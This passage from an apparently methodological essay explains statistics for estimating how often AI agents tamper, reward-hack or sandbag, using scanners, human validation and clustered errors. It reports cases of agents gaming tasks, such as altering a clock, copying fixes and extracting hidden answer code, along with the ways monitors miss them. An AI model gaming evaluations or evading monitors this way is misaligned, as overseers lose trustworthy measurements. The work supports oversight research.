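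The matching 5% figures correctly show that both variants tamper at the same rate, once per 500,000 tokens, because a fixed window measures events per token. They are wrong only when presented as the share of runs that contain tampering. To estimate that share, the evaluator should read the same fraction of each transcript. Reading one seventh of each takes the same total number of tokens and gives 2.9% for A and 7.1% for B, which preserves the ratio between them. Multiplying by seven recovers 20% and 50%. This correction works because each affected run contains only one event. If events repeat within a run, the evaluator needs the block weights described above.

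Keyword windows and filters can produce the same artefact less visibly, for example when an evaluator gives the reader only the first ten matches from each transcript. A longer transcript has more matches, so the reader sees a smaller share of them. Recording the number of tokens read and the total for each transcript makes such imbalances easy to check.

### How well readers cope with long text

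A model may overlook part of a transcript even when all of it fits in the context window. In 2023, researchers found that language models used information at the start and end of a long input better than information in the middle, an effect that became known as "lost in the middle". Newer models differ so much that an evaluator can't assume this pattern holds for any particular model.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, inserted invented facts into text based on Balzac's novels and asked four models questions about them. They varied the length of the text from 10% to 100% of each model's maximum and placed the facts at ten depths. The models' accuracy at retrieving stated facts was as follows:

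| Model | Longest text, tokens | Average over all lengths | At the longest text | Effect of position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 1,000,000 | 98.4% | 99.0% | almost none |
| Deepseek-v3.2-chat | 128,000 | 99.4% | 99.0% | almost none |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 272,000 | 96.4% | 89.0% | falls to about 80% at the midpoint |
| Claude-4.5-haiku | 175,000 | 78.7% | 68.0% | worse in the middle, especially for inferences |

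Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also found that telling ChatGPT-5-mini to answer only if the text contained the answer lowered its accuracy at full length from 89% to 72%. A scanner told to report only what it is certain of may likewise miss more in long transcripts. The researchers also scattered ten facts through the text in nine patterns. ChatGPT-5-mini retrieved all ten when most lay near the edges and none when they clustered in the middle. The researchers ran only one quiz per pattern with each prompt, so this is weak evidence about scattered facts in general. None of these four models is still at the frontier, but evaluators often choose small, cheap models for scanning.

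Finding a stated fact is also easier than noticing that something is wrong. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tested how well two models detect errors in long answers. GPT-4o, which writes out its judgement, generally did worse on longer answers and on errors in the middle. A classifier that outputs a score was less sensitive to length, but did best with errors near the end. Different kinds of judge can therefore miss errors in different parts of the same transcript.

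Experiments on agent transcripts mostly ask the reader to name the exact step that went wrong. The methods that Qi and colleagues compared with their own fell from 35–50% accuracy on short runs to below 15% on long ones. *DeFA* (2026), which presents a method that traces dependencies between steps, reports 45.8% accuracy on runs of 11 to 32 steps but 17.2% on runs of 33 to 130. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), performance on the longest quarter of runs fell more for locating the first error than for judging individual steps, although one model with its reasoning mode on declined fairly little.

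These declines exaggerate how much worse readers get as transcripts grow. A random guess at the step containing the error is right one time in ten on a ten-step run and one time in a hundred on a hundred-step run, so finding the exact step gets harder even if the reader stays equally attentive. Longer failed runs also contain more errors that could be mistaken for the right one. Detecting whether a transcript contains any tampering is an easier task, and an evaluator who only needs to do that should measure the detection rate directly, by inserting the same act at several depths into clean transcripts of different lengths. If the reader catches fewer cases in longer transcripts, it will underestimate the tampering rate of the variant with longer runs, even if it reads every transcript in full.

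### Runs that stop too early

Text can also be missing because the agent never produced it. If an agent reaches its token limit without tampering, it might still have tampered had the run continued. Statisticians call this a censored observation, because observation ended without showing whether the event would eventually occur. The observation is also censored if a reader finds no tampering in the first 25,000 tokens of a longer transcript and stops there.

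Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study time until death or relapse, deals with such gaps. The survival curve S(t) is the probability that a run has had no event by the end of turn t. The usual estimate, named after Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier, is

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), over all turns i up to t,

where dᵢ is the number of runs with their first event at turn i, and nᵢ is the number still running without an event just before it. A censored run counts in nᵢ until it stops and then drops out.

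Suppose 20 of 400 runs tamper within the first 50 turns. Another 100 runs reach the token limit at turn 50 without tampering, which leaves 280, and 28 of these tamper by turn 100. The estimate is

S(100) = (1 − 20/400) × (1 − 28/280) = 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855,

so 14.5% of runs would tamper within 100 turns if none hit the limit. Counting the 100 censored runs as clean gives 48/400 = 12%, and discarding them gives 48/300 = 16%. A variant with the same tendency but shorter turns might never hit the limit and would show the full 14.5%.

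The method assumes that runs that stopped would have been as likely to tamper later as runs that continued. Token limits may violate this assumption, because an agent that uses up its tokens by turn 50 may be stuck, and a stuck agent may be more likely to tamper. If every run has the same token limit, measuring time in tokens instead of turns avoids the problem, because all surviving runs then stop at the same point, where the curve ends.

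The evaluator also needs to record why each run ended. If the agent had ended those 100 runs at turn 50 by submitting its answer, it could no longer have tampered, so the runs would not be censored and the correct share of runs with tampering would be 12%. Software that treats every run without an event as censored will give 14.5% in both cases.

*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies the Kaplan–Meier formula to chatbot dialogues. It defines the event as the first turn whose safety score falls below a threshold, and it censors dialogues that stay safe for ten turns. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applies the formula to 84,540 runs in which an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. Every agent that kept waiting reached step 20, so the final share of failures needed no survival analysis, but the curves were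 useful for showing when failures happened.

Bogdanov and colleagues also modelled the hazard, which is the probability of an event at a given step for runs that have not had one yet. Their regression gives each step its own baseline and estimates how the model and the experimental conditions raise or lower the odds. As a single summary, they used the area under the survival curve up to step 20, which is the average number of steps an agent waited. It was 16.5 over all runs.

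Choosing where to start reading needs as much care as choosing where to stop. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) studies how long models stick to a correct answer over eight turns of pressure, and it keeps only conversations in which the first answer was correct. This filter suits the paper's purpose, but it leaves a weaker model with fewer conversations and probably easier questions, so the consistency curves of a weaker and a stronger model may cover different questions.

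Survival curves can also show that an evaluation stopped too soon to separate the variants. *One Battle After Another* (2025) tracks instruction-following in dialogues of up to 50 turns. MiniMax-M2 initially performed about as well as GPT-5 and Gemini-3.0-Pro, but its performance dropped sharply after turn 10 and was indistinguishable from the second tier by turn 15. An evaluator who stopped at turn 10 would have placed it among the best models.

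### How token limits change measured success

The same reasoning applies when the event is success. McFadyen and colleagues, at the AI Security Institute (AISI), plotted the share of runs that had succeeded within a given number of tokens. They gave models far more tokens than most published evaluations do and allowed repeated submissions. Raising the limit from the typical 1 million tokens to 10 million added 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems. Raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, and HealthBench, a medical one, each gained only 0.3 points. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and its gains varied widely between models.

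To judge whether a curve had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues compared success at the limit with success at half the limit and converted the difference into a gain per tenfold increase in tokens:

g = [y(limit) − y(limit/2)]/log₁₀ 2.

They treated any rise below one percentage point per tenfold increase as a plateau. That threshold corresponds to 0.3 points over the last doubling. On most of the main benchmarks each curve covers about 500 runs, so 0.3 points is one and a half runs, and two late successes are enough to classify a curve as still rising. The classification is informative for curves that clearly rise, but not for nearly flat ones.

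AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 account of this research, explains why token limits distort results unevenly. Agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Models solved about 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks only with 10 million tokens or more. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million. AISI also reports gains of about 25% on software tasks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The tiny gain on SWE-Bench Pro is consistent with this, because McFadyen and colleagues measured it from a typical limit of 16 million.

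The gap measured between models depends on the token limit. AISI estimates the length of cybersecurity task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. For the best current models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Newer models gained more than older ones, and for models released over the past year, the fitted rate of progress was about 60% greater at the higher limit. Two variants that tie at 2.5 million tokens may therefore differ considerably at 50 million, and more runs at the lower limit would not reveal the difference.

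## How mistakes by the reader distort the measured rate

Even after reading every transcript in full, a reader will miss some tampering and flag some honest work. Sensitivity is the share flagged among transcripts that contain tampering, and specificity is the share left unflagged among those that don't. An evaluator who knows both can calculate the rate the reader would report for any given true rate, and can estimate the true rate from the reported one.

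### From the true rate to the observed rate

If the true rate is θ, the reader correctly flags a share Se × θ of all transcripts and wrongly flags a share (1 − Sp)(1 − θ). The observed rate is the sum:

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ).

Suppose variant A tampers in 5% of its runs and variant B in 10%, and the reader has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 98%. Then

A: 0.5 × 5% + 0.02 × 95% = 4.4%

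B: 0.5 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 6.8%.

The true gap of 5 points shrinks to 2.4. Collecting the terms in θ shows why:

p = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × θ.

Youden's J (Se + Sp − 1) is 0.48 here, so the measured gap between any two variants is 48% of the true gap. The evaluator needs about 3.3 times as many transcripts to detect this smaller gap with the same power.

Variant A's observed rate looks accurate only because the reader's mistakes nearly cancel. Among 400 transcripts, the reader misses 10 of the 20 with tampering and wrongly flags about 8 honest ones. The mistakes would cancel exactly at a true rate of 3.8%. The reader underestimates rates above that and overestimates rates below it, so a variant that never tampers appears to do so in 2% of its runs. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a similar cancellation. Its language-model judge, which checked whether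 recommended titles were in a catalogue, made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but these shifted the measured rate by only 4 points. A judge like this can estimate a rate fairly well but still be unreliable on individual items.

Splitting transcripts into chunks multiplies the false positives. If the reader wrongly flags 1% of clean chunks, and a flag on any chunk flags the transcript, then a clean transcript of 20 chunks gets a flag with probability

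1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%.

At 40 chunks, the false-positive rate for a transcript is 33%, so a variant that writes transcripts twice as long appears much worse even if neither variant ever tampers. Keeping the rate for a 20-chunk transcript at 2% requires a false-positive rate of about 0.1% per chunk. These figures hold only if mistakes on different chunks are independent. If a misunderstanding of the task causes most of the mistakes, they will be concentrated in fewer transcripts.

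### Correcting the observed rate

Solving the equation for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1).

The corrected rate is (6.8% − 2%)/0.48 = 10% for variant B and (4.4% − 2%)/0.48 = 5% for variant A. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models' output. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the sensitivity and specificity from a validation set, a collection of transcripts that people have also labelled.

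The correction removes the bias but adds uncertainty. If the evaluator scans n transcripts, and the validation set has m₁ transcripts with the behaviour and m₀ without it, the standard error is approximately

SE = (1/J) × √(p(1 − p)/n + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀).

For variant B, the standard error from 400 independent transcripts would be 1.5 points with a perfect reader. With the imperfect reader it is 2.6 points, even if the evaluator knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly. If the evaluator estimates them from 100 labelled transcripts of each kind, the standard error rises to 3.9 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 18%.

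Most of the added uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, because 90% of the transcripts are clean and each one could produce a false positive. At this 10% true rate, a one-point error in the estimated specificity moves the corrected rate about as far as a nine-point error in the estimated sensitivity. The evaluator in this example would therefore do better to label about 57 transcripts with tampering and 143 without, which lowers the standard error to 3.7 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a procedure that divides the labels adaptively to shorten the confidence interval.

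With very few labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used more labels to test its classifier, which judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. The classifier had a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. The researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below the false-positive rate of 3.2%.

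The interval came from a bootstrap, which imitates repeated sampling by drawing repeatedly from the data. Each of 10,000 rounds drew 82 papers with replacement, drew a new sensitivity and specificity from the range consistent with the validation labels, and applied the correction. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. An evaluator of agents could do the same with tasks in place of papers, keeping all the runs of a task together because they tend to resemble each other.

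### When the errors differ between variants

If the reader is equally accurate on both variants, its mistakes shrink the measured gap between them but cannot reverse it or create a gap where none exists. If its accuracy differs between variants, its mistakes can reverse a real gap or create a false one. Suppose variant A tampers in 8% of runs and variant B in 12%. The reader's specificity is 98% for both, but it catches 70% of A's tampering and only 40% of B's, perhaps because B doesn't comment on what it is doing. The observed rates are 7.4% for A and 6.6% for B, so the worse variant looks better, and more runs would make the evaluator more confident in that wrong conclusion.

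Correcting both rates with a pooled sensitivity of 55% gives 10.3% for A and 8.6% for B. This widens the false gap from 0.9 points to 1.7, because the correction divides the gap by J. Correcting each variant's rate with its own sensitivity recovers the true rates of 8% and 12%. At a true rate of 5%, a three-point difference in specificity between variants creates a gap of almost three points in the measured rates, while a three-point difference in sensitivity creates a gap of 0.15 points.

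*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied this problem with simulations and with two small language models' answers to exam questions. In one set of simulations, J was 0.3 for one model and rose from 0.3 to 0.6 for the other. When the difference in J was largest, the shared correction was more biased than the uncorrected judge, and its intervals contained the true gap less often.

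In the real data, one judge had a J of 0.09 for biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for those from Qwen 2.5 7B. A correction shared by both models gave a confidently negative estimate of the difference between them, although the true difference was positive. The judges did better on mathematics, but one judge's raw verdicts still gave a difference of −4.6 points when the true difference was +0.3. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model before sharing a correction. Sharing requires an interval for the difference in J that includes zero, but with few labels the interval may include zero only because it is wide.

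Another approach is to build the reader's habits into the statistical analysis. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, fit regression models to transcripts or answers that both people and automated graders have scored. For a yes-or-no label, a model of this kind could be

log-odds of a flag = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × variant + β₃ × grader × variant.

β₁ measures how much more likely the scanner is than people to flag a transcript, β₂ measures the difference between variants, and β₃ measures how much the gap between the scanner and human labels changes from one variant to another. Further terms can test whether a grader is biased toward long answers or is inconsistent on particular items. The worked examples use simulated data, so they show how to fit the models but not how large these biases are in practice.

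When the behaviour is rare, β₃ can be nonzero even if the reader is equally accurate on both variants. In the opening example, such a reader lowered the log-odds of a flag by 0.13 for A and by 0.42 for B, only because B tampers more. A nonzero β₃ is a reason to estimate sensitivity and specificity for each variant, but it doesn't prove that the scanner is biased towards one of them.

### How accurate scanners are

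Mohl and colleagues built four scanners for flaws in agent benchmarks and ran each with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The scanners looked for ground truth access, where the agent can see the answer; tool failures; tasks that an agent can pass by guessing; and unclear answer formats. People graded 770 transcripts to develop the scanners and 742 to test them. These totals add the counts for the four flaws, so a transcript graded for two flaws probably counts twice. Both people and scanners rated severity from 0 to 3, and a rating of 2 or more counted as a flaw.

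For the test, Mohl and colleagues sampled flagged and unflagged transcripts separately within each benchmark, aiming for 25 of each, and weighted each transcript by the inverse of its chance of selection. The table includes F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision (the share of flags that are correct), which ranges from 0 to 1.

| Flaw | Graded transcripts | With the flaw | GPT-5.4: sensitivity, specificity, F1 | Sonnet 4.6: sensitivity, specificity, F1 |
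| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ground truth access | 333 | 62 | 0.70, 0.84, 0.50 | 0.42, 0.95, 0.50 |
| Unclear answer format | 163 | 20 | 0.25, 0.97, 0.30 | 0.45, 0.89, 0.37 |
| Guessing | 79 | 19 | 0.93, 0.86, 0.74 | 0.44, 0.94, 0.54 |
| Tool failure | 167 | 10 | 0.74, 0.89, 0.27 | 0.17, 0.92, 0.14 |

Only 16% of GPT-5.4's tool-failure flags were correct, even though its specificity was 0.89. The figures imply that about 3% of the transcripts had this flaw, while the scanner flagged about 13%. Counting a transcript as flagged if either model flagged it raised sensitivity for unclear formats to 0.61, at a specificity of 0.87. For tool failures, the same rule lowered specificity to 0.83 and hardly improved sensitivity.

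Many of the mistakes came from misunderstanding a particular benchmark. In CORE-Bench, agents must reproduce published research and install software packages that were deliberately left out. GPT-5.4 often reported the missing packages as tool failures, while Sonnet 4.6 correctly treated them as intended. In Tau2-bench, where the agent converses with a simulated customer, GPT-5.4 flagged the customer's ordinary replies as leaked answers. Both scanners flagged nearly every CVE-Bench transcript for ground truth access, because its hacking tasks require agents to look for hidden information.

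The scanners also found real flaws. In CORE-Bench, agents could read answers straight from the plotting code, and in SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software bugs, an agent copied the official fix from the project's history. Mohl and colleagues had few graded transcripts per benchmark, so these cases are better evidence of what kinds of mistakes to expect than of how often they occur.

Running the same scanner twice is a poor check for misunderstandings like these, because a scanner can consistently repeat the same misreading. Mohl and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Repeated runs of the GPT-5.4 ground-truth scanner agreed at 0.74, but the two models' tool-failure scanners agreed with each other at only 0.18.

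Seeing a scanner's output can also bias the human labels. The people who graded the development set could not use the scanners, but those who graded the test set could see the scanners' output. Graders may accept a flag that comes with a plausible explanation, which makes specificity look better, and may stop looking when there is no flag, which hides missed cases and makes sensitivity look better. Agreement between people and scanners was higher in the test set for seven of the eight combinations of flaw and model. For GPT-5.4 on answer formats, kappa rose from 0.19 to 0.74. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but the two sets also contained different benchmarks, so the size of the effect is unknown. Dubois and colleagues recommend that human raters not see the scanner's output.

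Their own refusal scanner did far better, with an F1 of 0.998 and 99.0% accuracy across four categories of refusal. It is unclear which model produced these scores. The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner model validated on 400 transcripts, but the next sentence attributes the scores to Sonnet 4. This matters because Dubois and colleagues advise validating a scanner again after changing its model. The validation was also less demanding than it could have been, since the researcher who labelled the transcripts used the results to refine the definition of a refusal and then tested the new version on the same validation set. Still, much of the difference from Mohl and colleagues' results is probably real, because a refusal is usually visible in the transcript, whereas recognising a tool failure may require knowing how the benchmark's designers meant it to work.

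METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI agents on long tasks, released a dataset called MALT for validating scanners. It contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models, 2,690 of which people reviewed. Its main categories are reward hacking, where an agent exploits the task or its environment in an unintended way, and sandbagging, where it underperforms on purpose. When METR allowed its scanners to flag 5% of benign transcripts, the best ones caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. If 1% of an agent's runs contained reward hacking, a scanner that caught 87% of it and flagged 5% of benign runs would flag 5.8% of all runs, and only 15% of its flags would be correct.

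Accuracy in real evaluations may be lower. METR prompted models to produce most of the bad behaviour in the dataset, and such examples are often obvious. Only 103 transcripts show unprompted reward hacking. The headline figures also come from separating bad runs from entirely benign ones, with ambiguous cases left out. The scanner can miss even blatant cases. In one run, an agent altered the clock so that its program appeared a thousand times faster, and the scanner, using o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10.

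MALT also includes 8,229 unreviewed transcripts that METR presumes are benign, and METR estimates that 6% of these labels are wrong. An evaluator who treated them all as benign would measure a specificity of only 94% for a perfect scanner, because the scanner would correctly flag about 490 mislabelled transcripts and these would count as false positives. METR therefore tested its scanners only on the reviewed transcripts. It also warns that the share of bad behaviour in MALT does not indicate how common such behaviour is, since it selected many of the runs because they looked suspicious.

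### How large the validation set should be

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of verified positives, not the number of clean transcripts in the validation set. Mohl and colleagues calculate that 100 positives give a margin of about ±8.5 points if the true sensitivity is 85%. (The usual normal approximation gives ±7.0, but an exact interval extends 8.5 points below the estimate.) Finding 100 positives by random sampling requires screening about 1,000 transcripts if 10% contain the behaviour, and about 10,000 if 1% do.

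Mohl and colleagues oversampled flagged transcripts but still had fewer than 100 positives for each flaw, and only ten for tool failures. GPT-5.4 caught nine of those ten, but its estimated sensitivity was 74% rather than 90% because the one it missed came from the unflagged transcripts and so represented many others. The 95% interval ran from 42% to 100%.

Planting violations takes less work, but it may make the scanner look better than it is. When Mohl and colleagues told agents to announce that they had seen the answer, the scanners almost always detected it. When the researchers only made the answer available, agents often ignored it and did the task honestly. Mohl and colleagues used planted violations to develop the scanners but excluded those violations from the accuracy figures.

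Clean transcripts are easier to find, but the evaluator may need more of them. Measuring a specificity of 98% to within one point takes about 750 clean transcripts. In a comparison, these requirements apply to each variant unless the evaluator has evidence that the scanner is equally accurate on both.

### Combining many cheap labels with a few expensive ones

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the sensitivity and specificity from the validation set also hold for the transcripts being measured. Prediction-powered inference avoids this assumption by having people label a random part of those same transcripts. The estimate starts from the rate in the human labels and adjusts it for any difference between the scanner's rate on all transcripts and its rate on the labelled ones:

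θ = human rate + λ × (scanner's rate on all − scanner's rate on the labelled part).

For example, suppose the scanner flags 6.8% of variant B's 400 transcripts. People read a random 100 of them and find tampering in 10, while the scanner flags 7 of the same 100. With λ = 1, the estimate is 10% + (6.8% − 7%) = 9.8%. The scanner can be badly biased without biasing the estimate, because its average error affects its rates on the 400 and the 100 equally and cancels. The weight λ determines how much the scanner counts, and the PPI++ method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible.

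The scanner helps more when it is more accurate. With a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 98%, the standard error is 2.7 points, compared with 3.0 for the 100 human labels alone. Scanning all 400 transcripts therefore reduces the error as much as about 22 extra human readings would. A scanner with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would match about 145 extra readings. If the evaluator instead used the 100 random labels only to estimate the weaker scanner's sensitivity and specificity, about ten of them would be positives, and the Rogan–Gladen correction would have a standard error of about 5 points, which is larger than the error from ignoring the scanner.

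Prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice when people can label a random sample from every variant. Rogan–Gladen remains useful when the labels come from an earlier study or from a set deliberately enriched with positives, provided the scanner is equally accurate on the transcripts being evaluated.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how many transcripts to give to the expensive reader. Let V be the variance of the expensive labels, which is θ(1 − θ) for a yes-or-no behaviour, and let E be the average squared difference between cheap and expensive labels, which is then simply the share on which they disagree. If a cheap label costs c and an expensive one C, the best share to label twice is

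√((c/C) × E/(V − E)).

Suppose a scan costs a hundredth as much as a human reading and the true rate is 10%, so V is 0.09. The weaker scanner disagrees with people on 6.8% of transcripts, so people should read 18% of what it scans. This gives the same precision as human reading alone at about 16% lower cost. The better scanner disagrees on 1.9%, so people need to read only 5%, which saves about 70%. An evaluator with a fixed set of 400 transcripts may not have enough to scan to achieve these savings.

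If the cheap labels are poor enough, the best share is 100%. This happens once E reaches C/(C + c) times V, which is just below V when scans are cheap. At a true rate of 3%, V is 0.029, and the weaker scanner disagrees with people on 3.4% of transcripts, so paying for its labels would be a waste under this rule. Rare behaviours need very accurate scanners, because even a low false-positive rate can produce more false positives than there are real cases.

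An evaluator can save more by choosing which transcripts people read. In active evaluation, the chance that a person labels a transcript is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error of the scanner's label, capped at 100%. People are therefore more likely to read transcripts that the scanner is likely to misclassify, and the estimate weights each correction by the inverse of that chance. This applies Neyman's rule to the scanner's mistakes instead of to the behaviour itself.

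Angelopoulos and colleagues tested active evaluation by estimating how often people would prefer GPT-4's answers to Claude 2.1's. A small language model supplied the cheap labels, and the majority verdict of ten judgements by a larger one stood in for the expensive labels. For an error of about 5 points, active evaluation needed roughly 40% of the budget that expensive labels alone required. That result relied on tuning the method on comparisons between other models, and the improvement was smaller when they had to start with 200 expensive labels instead. On a question-answering dataset with real human labels, choosing items actively did little better than choosing them at random, because the cheap model's uncertainty did not predict its mistakes well.

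### What to do with flagged runs

A flag can also change a score, and the evaluator has to decide how. METR (2026) encountered this problem when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended overwhelmingly on the treatment of these runs:

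| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model solves a task by legitimate means, but understates its ability if it cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets past the scorer. Discarding runs with cheating would be harmless if cheating occurred at random, but in METR's data doing so removed every run of several long tasks that had the most influence on the estimate.

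The reader's mistakes add to this uncertainty. Suppose that in 100 runs of long tasks a model succeeds honestly in 10, cheats successfully in 40 and fails in 50. The success rate is 10% if cheating counts as failure, 17% if the evaluator discards those runs and 50% if cheating counts as success. Suppose also that the scanner catches 87% of the cheating and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs, as METR's best one did for reward hacking. If cheating counts as failure, 9.5 honest successes and 5.2 undetected cheats count as successes, and the measured rate is 15% instead of 10%. A variant that had the same 10 honest successes but never cheated would score 9.5%, so the scanner's mistakes alone would make the cheating variant look about one and a half times as capable.

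## How many independent observations the transcripts contain

Most of the standard errors so far treat each transcript as an independent observation. In the tampering example, though, each variant's 400 transcripts come from 40 tasks, each run ten times. If an agent tampers in one run of a task, perhaps because the task's tests are hard to pass honestly, it is more likely to tamper in the other nine. Another run of the same task therefore adds less information than a run of a new task.

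Turns within a run depend on each other more directly, because the model reads its earlier turns before writing the next one. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) simulated over 200,000 conversations and found that models that went wrong did not recover. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran coding agents ten times on each task. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and these small differences grew into different strategies.

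Suppose an evaluator labels every turn in 400 runs of 50 turns each and treats the labels as 20,000 independent observations. If every turn in a run gets the same label, the labels contain no more information than 400 observations, and the usual formula gives a standard error about seven times too small (a factor of √50). That is the worst case, but the standard error can be much too small even when the turns in a run are only weakly correlated.

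### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much observations in the same group resemble each other:

ρ = σb²/(σb² + σw²).

For runs grouped by task, σb² is the variance between the tasks' true rates, and σw² is the average variance between runs of the same task. If all tasks have the same rate, ρ is 0. If runs of the same task always have the same outcome, but outcomes differ between tasks, ρ is 1.

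The sum of m observations has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each of which is ρ times the variance. The variance of their average is therefore larger than it would be for independent observations by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

This factor is called the design effect. With 10 runs per task and ρ = 0.3, it is 3.7, so 400 runs carry as much information as 400/3.7 = 108 independent ones, which is the effective sample size. At a tampering rate of 10%, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points instead of 1.5. With 400 transcripts per variant, the power to tell 10% from 20% falls from 98% under independence to about 54%. For turns, even a ρ of 0.2 gives 50-turn runs a design effect of 10.8, so a standard error that treats turns as independent is 3.3 times too small.

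To estimate ρ, the evaluator can take σw² as the average sample variance within tasks, and σb² as the variance of the observed task rates minus σw²/m. The subtraction is needed because rates based on only a few runs differ partly by chance. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) omits it. The omission has little effect for the questions that were run 64 times, but with the 8 runs used for one expensive model, a true ρ of 0.30 would be estimated at about 0.36.

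### Clustered standard errors

With the data in hand, the evaluator can calculate the standard error without estimating ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the clustered standard error, which economists and other social scientists use for grouped data:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)).

SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of observations, s_ic is the score of observation i in cluster c, and s̄ is the overall average. When two runs of a task both score above average or both score below it, the product of their deviations from s̄ is positive. If runs of the same task tend to agree, these products tend to have a positive sum, which makes the clustered standard error larger than SE.

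When every task has the same number of runs, dividing the standard deviation of the 40 tasks' rates by √40 gives almost the same standard error. Clustering by task also accounts for correlation between turns, since all the turns in a run belong to the same task.

Miller compared the two standard errors on three benchmarks, using results from Anthropic's models.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
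| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

In DROP and RACE-H, which test reading comprehension, a cluster is the set of questions about one passage. DROP's ratio implies that its 9,622 questions provide only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones. MGSM is closer to an agent evaluation with repeated runs, because it includes each mathematics problem in ten languages. Its ratio implies a ρ of about 0.28.

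Tasks can also belong to clusters, such as bugs from the same software project. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured ρ at about 0.04 for projects in SWE-bench Verified, and at 0.74 for mathematics problems generated from the same template. When Qiu drew 100 of these problems from 10 templates, the score's standard deviation was 9.2 points, compared with 2.7 for 100 templates. The 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time.

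Clustered methods also need a reasonable number of clusters. Qiu drew 40 SWE-bench tasks from two projects and computed nominal 95% intervals by resampling whole projects. The intervals contained the true score 53% of the time. With a single project they never did, because one project contains no information about how projects differ. Taking ρ from other systems' results on the same benchmark and widening the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect brought their coverage to 94–95%. An evaluator whose 40 tasks come from two or three codebases should therefore look for earlier results on those tasks before relying on a clustered formula.

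### More runs or more tasks

With T tasks and m runs of each, the variance of the measured rate has two parts:

σb²/T + σw²/(Tm).

More runs reduce only the right-hand term, while more tasks reduce both. At a rate of 10% and ρ = 0.3, σb² is 0.027 and σw² is 0.063, which gives the following standard errors.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 2.9 points |
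| 40 | 20 | 800 | 2.7 points |
| 40 | unlimited | unlimited | 2.6 points |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 2.2 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 1.5 points |

Doubling the runs on the same 40 tasks hardly helps, but spreading the original 400 runs over 80 tasks gives a more precise estimate than any number of runs on 40. Mustahsan and colleagues give the same formula and conclude that an evaluator with a fixed number of runs should use as many tasks as possible. They don't account for the cost of writing good tasks, which can far exceed the cost of running them. The evaluator also needs at least two runs of some tasks to estimate σw². Elsewhere in the paper, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a confidence interval that pools all the runs as if they were independent, an error Miller warns against.

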